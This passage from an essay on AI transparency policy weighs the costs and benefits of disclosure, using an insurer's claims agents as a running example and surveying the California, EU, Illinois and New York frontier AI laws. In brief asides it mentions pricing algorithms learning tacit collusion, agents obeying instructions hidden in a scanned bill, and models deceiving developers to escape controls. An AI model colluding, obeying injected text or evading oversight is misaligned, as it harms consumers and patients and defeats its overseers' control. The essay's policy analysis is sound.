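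The two cases suggest that publishing prices is most dangerous where sellers know little about one another. In health care, the closest equivalent to the Danish figures would be a list of what each insurer pays each hospital for an operation. A hospital that had accepted less than its neighbours would see the difference and ask for more. Publishing the share of refusals that patients overturn is safer, because it doesn't reveal what rival hospitals charge.

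Pricing algorithms could make the Danish problem worse. According to *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025), many studies have found that such algorithms can learn to charge more than competitive prices without being told to collude, communicating directly or having rivals' private data. In the model in *Learning to Charge More* (2025), each algorithm has only its own profits and everyone's public prices to learn from, and prices can still settle at a high level. These results come from models and simulations, but they suggest that algorithms may need only public prices to keep prices high. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) points out that the law of collusion focuses on explicit agreements, so sellers may legally reach the prices an agreement would produce without making one. An algorithm could also respond to a rival's price cut within minutes,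 while Danish suppliers had to wait months for a newsletter.

American prosecutors have so far concentrated on private data. In November 2025 RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, agreed to settle a government lawsuit over its use of landlords' confidential information. Fenwick's *DOJ's RealPage Settlement* explains that live recommendations could use only the landlord's own data and public information, and that any confidential data used for training had to be at least 12 months old. RealPage also could not use models covering an area smaller than a state, according to Real Estate News (2025). Newsday reported that the settlement needed a judge's approval and that the company did not have to admit wrongdoing. A critic quoted by Common Dreams objected that using public data to fix prices is still price fixing.

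A publisher could apply the same limits to hospital prices by releasing only old regional averages. Employers would lose the detail they need to bargain, but hospitals couldn't use the figures to track one another. A regulator could still examine the current prices confidentially. *Learning to Charge More* describes a proposed statistical audit that a regulator could run on the data a pricing algorithm collects.

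### Effort that produces nothing

Some information is valuable to whoever has it but worthless to society. The economist Jack Hirshleifer explained why in *The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity* (1971).

Suppose hail will destroy one of two farmers' crops, each worth 100. Each farmer is equally likely to lose his crop, and neither can prevent it. A speculator who learns early which crop will survive can trade on that knowledge at a profit, so he will pay for a forecast. His profit comes from the people he trades with, and the forecast saves no crops, so society loses whatever he spent on it.

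Publishing the forecast could make things worse. If neither farmer knows who will be hit, they can agree to share the surviving crop, and each is guaranteed 50. If they read the forecast first, the farmer whose crop will survive will refuse to share. The total harvest doesn't change, but the farmers lose their insurance.

A health insurer's model might predict which customers will need expensive treatment. If the insurer published those predictions, other insurers could charge these people more or turn them away, where the law allowed it. Publishing an account of how AI agents decided past claims does not have this effect.

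Hirshleifer's argument weakens one part of the case for publication. In the insurer's table, the 5 million that patients recovered in wrongly refused claims was a transfer. If they spent 2 million on lawyers to recover it, society's gain would fall from 6 million to 4 million. But his argument doesn't affect the 9 million that outsiders gained from fewer errors and better comparison, because that gain comes from people acting differently.

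Watching people can also make them decide badly. In *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005), the economist Andrea Prat distinguishes seeing an expert's actions from seeing their results. An expert who wants to look competent and knows others can see his actions may ignore his own information and do what they expect a competent person to do.

Suppose people review appeals about a rare illness, and 30% of the appeals are valid. Half of the reviewers always judge correctly, and the other half guess and pay half of the appeals. No reviewer knows which kind he is. Outsiders see the decisions but never learn which appeals were valid. Good reviewers pay 30% of appeals and guessers pay 50%, so paying an appeal makes a reviewer look more like a guesser.

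| What outsiders see | Chance that the reviewer is a good one |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% |
| He pays the appeal | 37.5% |
| He refuses the appeal | 58% |

When the evidence suggests that an appeal is valid, paying it is the right decision 56% of the time. The reviewer refuses anyway, to protect his reputation, and other reviewers do the same until every valid appeal fails. If outsiders could later find out which decisions were wrong, he would do best to follow the evidence.

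The managers who instruct AI agents have careers to protect, unlike the agents themselves. Developers can also cause the problem by training a model to produce reasoning that looks good to readers, which is part of why OpenAI hid the raw reasoning of o1. Prat's argument therefore supports publishing how often decisions are wrong before publishing individual decisions, but it does not support hiding both.

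### Notices that nobody uses

Law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that most compulsory disclosure fails because people do not read it, do not understand it, or cannot use it to make better choices. People might manage any single notice, but they receive far too many from banks, doctors, shops and websites. Lawmakers keep adding more because notices look cheap and few people oppose them.

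There is good evidence that people rarely read software licence agreements. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in every thousand opened the licence agreement, and most of those read little of it.

This is a strong objection to the long notice that patients receive when they buy a policy. It is weaker when the insurer explains a refusal to a patient, because she has a reason to read the explanation. It is also weaker for error rates, because a reporter or regulator can read them on behalf of thousands of patients. But if nobody reads the figures, they would not reduce the insurer's errors or help employers choose an insurer.

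People who understand a disclosure may still be unable to act on it. *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), by Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, describes this as one of ten limits on transparency. Another is that a company can hide something important by releasing a lot of trivial material with it. Ananny and Crawford want people to look at the institutions and people around an algorithm as well as its code. Robodebt supports their argument, since the government kept raising false debts for nearly three years after people began to complain publicly.

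Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) accept that transparency alone does not repair harm in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written at the request of California's governor. They discuss the fear of "transparency washing", in which companies and governments pursue disclosure instead of more substantial change. They propose publishing information in a standard form and planning in advance how officials will analyse it and use it in decisions. Without such a plan, a disclosure rule may do some harm by letting a government claim it has dealt with the problem.

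### Security and medical records

Bommasani and colleagues believe that AI companies could be more open with little harm to other goals. They argue that the industry's practices are still immature, so more transparency need not yet mean less security or privacy. This is a judgment about companies that develop the most capable models, and they do not test it with measurements. The low transparency scores they cite make it plausible, since developers disclosed only 31% of the information an index covered about their measures for reducing risk.

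On security, they distinguish general accounts of a model's risks, which companies can usually publish safely, from details of a specific weakness, which companies should first give to whoever can fix it. If the insurer's agents obeyed instructions hidden in a scanned medical bill, for example, the insurer should tell the model's developer before it tells the public. It should not keep the weakness to itself, because attacks that work on one model often work on others, and a rival insurer may have the same problem.

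Bommasani and colleagues consider privacy a minor issue for most of the disclosures they want, such as how developers test their models, but not for companies' internal training data or detailed records of use. Privacy is much harder to protect in an insurer's claims records, where removing the names may not be enough. Latanya Sweeney explains in *k-Anonymity* (2002) how she found the medical records of William Weld, then governor of Massachusetts, in data released without names. She compared the dates of birth, sexes and postcodes with a public list of voters, and only one person matched. A published log of refused claims could expose patients with rare illnesses in the same way, though these patients have the most to gain if researchers study it.

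### What to show to whom

Most of these dangers come from a particular audience using a particular kind of information. Cofone and Strandburg would start by publishing error rates and the distribution of decisions across groups, which they think would not help cheats or competitors. If those figures look bad and the owner cannot justify them, it should have to reveal more.

An auditor, expert agency or court can review riskier material on the public's behalf without revealing it to cheats or rivals. Such overseers can neglect their work or side with the company, so Cofone and Strandburg advise choosing them according to who owns the system. They think an expert agency makes most sense for private companies. For the insurer, that would be its regulator.

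| What the insurer reveals | To whom | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Rates of error and overturned refusals, by illness and group of patients | The public | The insurer discourages appeals to improve its figures |
| The reason for a refusal, and what would have changed it | The patient concerned | She rewords a claim that has no merit |
| A general account of the agents' aims, data and tests | The public | It is too vague or too long to use |
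| Phrases and amounts that avoid a check | The regulator or an auditor | The rules leak, and people cheat |
| Individual claims records | The regulator and approved researchers | Someone identifies a patient |
| Current prices paid to each hospital | The regulator, with old regional averages for the public | Hospitals stop giving discounts |
| Code and full instructions | Auditors, or experts under a court order | Rivals copy the system |
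| A security weakness | The developer and other users first, the public after repair | Attackers exploit it before the repair |
| Predictions of a customer's future illness | That customer | Other insurers obtain them and refuse her cover |

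## Which rules change what it pays a firm to reveal?

Under confidential disclosure, the insurer would show its account of how the agents decide claims only to the insurance regulator, which may not pass it on. Rivals would never read the account, so the insurer would avoid the 4 million loss from copying but miss the 1 million of business that openness would have won. It would still spend 2 million preparing the account, and it would still repay 5 million to patients because the regulator can make it correct wrongful refusals.

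| Effect of telling only the regulator (millions, invented) | Insurer | Society |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the account | −2 | −2 |
| Repayments to patients | −5 | 0 |
| Fewer future errors | 0 | +6 |
| Better comparison of insurers | 0 | +3 |
| Total | −7 | +7 |

The insurer now loses 7 million instead of 10 million, so it will still refuse unless silence costs it more than 7 million.

With confidentiality, society gains 7 million instead of 6 million, but only if the regulator does everything the public would have done, including finding the faults that doctors and patients' associations would have found and publishing ratings that let employers compare insurers. If the regulator achieved less than 8 million of the 9 million in benefits, society would do better with open publication. Confidentiality therefore helps the insurer much more than it helps society, and its main advantage is that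 the insurer has less reason to resist.

### What a refusal has to cost

Suppose the regulator catches some of the insurers that refuse and makes them disclose and pay a fine. If q is the chance of getting caught and F is the fine in millions, refusing costs an insurer q × (7 + F) on average. It will disclose only if this exceeds 7, the cost of disclosing.

| Fine (millions) | Share of refusers the regulator must catch |
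|---|---|
| 1 | 87.5% |
| 3 | 70% |
| 15 | 32% |
| 28 | 20% |

With small fines, almost everything depends on detection. Rules can therefore work on any of five numbers.

| Number in the insurer's sum | Rules that change it |
|---|---|
| Cost of preparing the account | Standard forms, or accepting documents the company already has |
| Loss from copying | Redaction, confidential disclosure |
| Repayments and penalties for past faults | Safe harbours for companies that report their own faults |
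| Chance that a refusal comes to light | Registers, audits, protection for researchers and whistleblowers |
| Cost once it does | Fines, lost contracts |

The newest AI laws use most of these devices, but they apply to developers of the largest models, so they would not bind the insurer. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American think tank AEI, describes three state laws, in California, New York and Illinois, built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

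### California's public reports

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to the copy of the law in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025), these developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable risk that a developer's model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in one incident. When they release a model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results.

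Under California's SB 53, the company decides what level of ability makes a model dangerous, which safeguards to apply and how to use outside testers. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's legislative analysis, *SB 53* (2025), notes that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures. Because the company must follow the framework it writes, it has a reason to promise little.

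The company may black out whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Redaction reduces what the company loses from copying. But the law doesn't assign any official to routinely compare the two versions, so the company is usually the only judge of what is necessary.

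SB 53 also requires the company to send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its own models. It must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The summaries are exempt from public records requests. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that there is little guidance on what such reports should contain. It proposes that they cover what the models can do, how the company uses them, what safeguards it has, and who is responsible.

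An earlier version of the bill, before opponents objected, would have required independent audits from 2030, allowed fines of up to $10 million, protected contractors who blew the whistle and made companies publish their assessments of internal use. Legislators dropped the audits and the contractor protections, cut the top fine to $1 million and made the internal assessments confidential. Three of these four changes made withholding information less costly or harder to detect. Several trade groups opposed the bill or demanded changes, while Anthropic supported it.

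A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. If that deadline had applied to the Medicare portal, OpenAI would have had to report by 27 August at the latest, two weeks before it emailed Services Australia. But the report would have gone to California officials, and the incident probably would not have counted, because the definition covers deaths and injuries, catastrophic harm, and models that deceive their developer to escape its controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

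### The EU's documents for officials

The EU's AI Act gives regulators more information than it gives the public. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested each model, and hand it to the EU's AI Office on request. They must also publish a summary of the training data, using the European Commission's template. Article 78 of the Act requires officials to protect the trade secrets and source code they see.

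Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office. They choose many of their own methods and can try to show compliance without following the Act's voluntary code of practice. Companies that sign the code send the office reports without waiting for a request, but the office has to know what to request from the others.

Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. SB 53's ceiling is $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of the revenue of any company that has to publish a framework. California's law on training data is weaker still, with a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation, according to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026). The paper argues that a developer may rationally break such a law, because an honest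 disclosure could expose it to much larger claims over copyright or privacy. The developer is then in the same position as the insurer, except that copyright holders take the place of patients.

The Act's rules on high-risk uses come closer to covering the insurer, but they have not taken effect yet. The list of these uses includes pricing health insurance but does not mention claims handling. Even where the rules apply, companies will report serious incidents to the authorities and not to the public, as Allmendinger and colleagues point out.

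### Auditors in Illinois and a register in New York

Illinois has restored the audit requirement that California dropped. Its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. From January 2028, large developers must publish a framework much like California's and hire an independent auditor every year to check that they follow it.

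The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents. The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must describe any material departures from the law's requirements and assess the company's internal controls. Within 30 days, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

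The audit raises the chance that someone discovers a broken promise, but the company keeps much of the control. It chooses the auditor, may forbid note-taking and copying, and makes the redactions. Even the state receives the redacted version. The auditor mainly checks whether the company has done what its framework describes, so a company with a weak framework can pass. An auditor who hopes for next year's contract has some reason to be lenient, even without a financial interest as the Act defines it.

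Cofone and Strandburg recommend considering who funds auditors. They also suggest that unions or public interest groups could examine confidential material, perhaps with a legal duty of loyalty to the people they represent. In the insurer's case, a patients' association could send an expert who had signed a confidentiality agreement.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but developers have had to register since November, according to WXXI News's *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the New York law requires no audits and has no whistleblower provisions. It covers fewer models than the other two laws because it applies only to those whose computing cost more than $100 million, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

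Illinois will also have a register. From January 2027, large developers must file their names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and share the cost of administering the law. Developers that fail to file risk a penalty of $1,000 a day, and the state will publish a list of those that have filed.

A register helps an enforcer who does not know whom to inspect, as in New York City, which had no list of employers using hiring software. It helps much less with developers of the largest models, who are few and well known. A register of insurers, lenders and employers that let AI make most of their decisions would help more, but none of these laws creates one.

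| Law | Position in December 2026 | Who sees more than the public | What the company decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Office of Emergency Services | Risk thresholds, safeguards, redactions |
| EU duties on general-purpose models | In force, with fines possible since August | AI Office | Many of its methods for assessing risk |
| New York RAISE Act | Registration open, other duties from January 2027 | State officials, through periodic reports | How it manages the risks it describes |
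| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027, audits from 2028 | The auditor | Risk thresholds, choice of auditor, redactions |

### Safe harbours, contracts and whistleblowers

One kind of safe harbour shields outsiders from penalties when they test a system without the owner's permission. Bommasani and colleagues recommended it for people who evaluate AI models, along with protection for whistleblowers. California adopted only the whistleblower protection.

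Existing legal protection for outside testers is narrow. In May 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the main computer crime statute against people who test for security flaws in good faith. The policy does not stop a company from suing a researcher or closing her account, and it does not cover someone looking for unfair decisions. Testing the insurer from outside would mean sending it invented claims, which looks like fraud without a safe harbour. A regulator could license researchers to send such claims.

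The other kind of safe harbour protects owners who report their own faults. The US Environmental Protection Agency has offered one in its present form since 2000. A company that finds a violation through its own regular checks, reports it within 21 days and corrects it promptly can avoid the punitive part of the fine. The agency may still recover whatever the company saved by breaking the law.

For the insurer, that policy would cancel the fine but not the 5 million in repayments, so it would not by itself make disclosure profitable. Forgiving the repayments too would cut the insurer's loss from 7 million to 2 million, but it would also let the insurer keep money it owes patients and teach it that wrongful refusals are free if it confesses later.

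Contracts can make it expensive for firms to withhold information, even without a fine. If a government buys only from insurers that publish their error rates, and its contract is worth more than 7 million in profit to an insurer, that insurer will publish. The government does not have to catch violators, because an insurer that refuses automatically loses the contract.

Under a US rule from January 2024, insurers that run plans in public programmes such as Medicare Advantage must post figures on prior authorisation, the approval that some treatments need in advance. These include the share of requests refused and the share approved after an appeal. The first deadline was 31 March 2026. The figures combine all treatments, so a good average can hide wrongful refusals of one kind of operation. The rule does not cover plans that employers fund themselves.

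Whistleblower protection makes it more likely that a secret gets out. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger to the public or a breach of the law. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. Other employees can rely on an older state law, but it protects reports of illegal conduct, and a dangerous practice may be legal.

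Employees in California can sue over retaliation and recover their lawyers' fees, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Illinois protects the same narrow group and adds a state hotline. Large companies there must also let staff report anonymously and give them monthly updates on the investigation.

These laws will expose less as AI agents replace claims clerks, because most of the people who still know what is wrong will be the managers who gave the instructions.

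### Error rates first

Cofone and Strandburg's scheme would count unexplained errors and missing figures against a system's owner. It starts with what they call an error profile, which is how often the system wrongly refuses people and how often it wrongly approves them, overall and for each significant group. The owner would publish this along with the distribution of the system's decisions across groups and an explanation of how it estimated the errors.

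The direction of the errors can reveal more than their number. Suppose two insurers each decide 100,000 claims, of which 90,000 are valid.

| Invented figures | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Valid claims wrongly refused | 4,500 (5%) | 4,950 (5.5%) |
| Invalid claims wrongly paid | 500 (5%) | 50 (0.5%) |
| All errors | 5,000 | 5,000 |

Both insurers decide 95% of claims correctly. A is equally likely to get a valid and an invalid claim wrong, while B is 11 times as likely to get a valid claim wrong as an invalid one. B may have a good reason, but its errors favour it, so the scheme would require it to explain them. If the explanation were inadequate, B would have to disclose more, such as its agents' aims and the data behind them.

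| Error profile | What Cofone and Strandburg infer | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Few errors in any group | Cheating is rarely a real danger | Full disclosure where no commercial secret is at stake, tailored disclosure otherwise |
| Many errors | Fears about cheating and lost innovation are implausible | Disclosure of almost everything |
| A moderate number, evenly spread | The design may be a fair compromise | The public sees what nobody can exploit, an overseer sees the rest |
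| A moderate number, skewed or worse for some groups | The owner may be serving itself | The owner justifies the pattern or discloses more |

An owner could answer that it has never measured its errors, an excuse that protects bad firms when disclosure is voluntary. Cofone and Strandburg would treat the failure to measure as a fault in itself, and think policymakers might ban the system until someone measures its errors. The owner could still report how its decisions were distributed, since counting refusals by group does not require knowing which were wrong. Requiring owners to measure errors would also keep mandatory disclosure from discouraging testing.

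The weak point is who decides what counts as an error, since counting successful appeals misses the patients who gave up. Independent doctors could instead reassess a random sample of claims, but they would need to see paid claims as well as refused ones. In the example, about a third of each insurer's refusals are wrong (32% at A and 33% at B), so a sample of refusals alone would hardly distinguish the two insurers.

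Publishing the profile would remove the insurer's loss from copying but would still prompt some patients to appeal, so the insurer would not publish it voluntarily. None of the four AI laws above requires insurers to disclose error rates of this kind.

### Mines and faces

Two studies cited by Allmendinger and colleagues found that conduct improved after disclosure. The first examined American mines. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required mine owners that report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, to include their safety records in their financial reports. The government already published these records online, so the law only made them more visible to investors.

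Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017), in *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports*, compared mines owned by these companies with other mines, before and after the change. Safety citations fell by 11% and injuries by 13% relative to the other mines, while labour productivity fell by about 0.9%. Government inspectors issue the citations, so the improvement is not just companies reporting fewer accidents.

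The fall in productivity suggests that the companies gave something up for safety, as the insurer would if it stopped refusing valid claims. But printing the insurer's error rates in its annual report might influence its investors less, because a dangerous mine can cost investors money through closures and lawsuits, while a wrongful refusal that nobody appeals does not.

The second case involved no law. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. They used pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs misclassified lighter-skinned men at most 0.8% of the time and darker-skinned women up to 34.7% of the time.

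*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test. All three companies had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group. This suggests that being named mattered, but nobody had tested those two at the start, so they may have been improving as well. The named companies also knew which kind of test to prepare for.

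The researchers could send photographs to each program and check the answers without the owners' records. The companies also gained from fixing their programs, because customers prefer software that works. Outsiders cannot identify the insurer's wrongful refusals without its records, and the insurer does not gain from correcting them, so a single embarrassing audit would probably change less.

Companies can also comply with a disclosure rule without telling anyone much. Allmendinger and colleagues describe research on the cybersecurity warnings that companies give investors. These warnings were at first associated with later breaches, so readers could learn something from them. After the SEC issued guidance on them in 2011, companies began to include the warnings whether or not they were especially exposed, and the association weakened. Warnings about AI are spreading in the same way. In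 2023, 12% of S&P 500 companies named AI as a material risk, and in 2025, 72% did.
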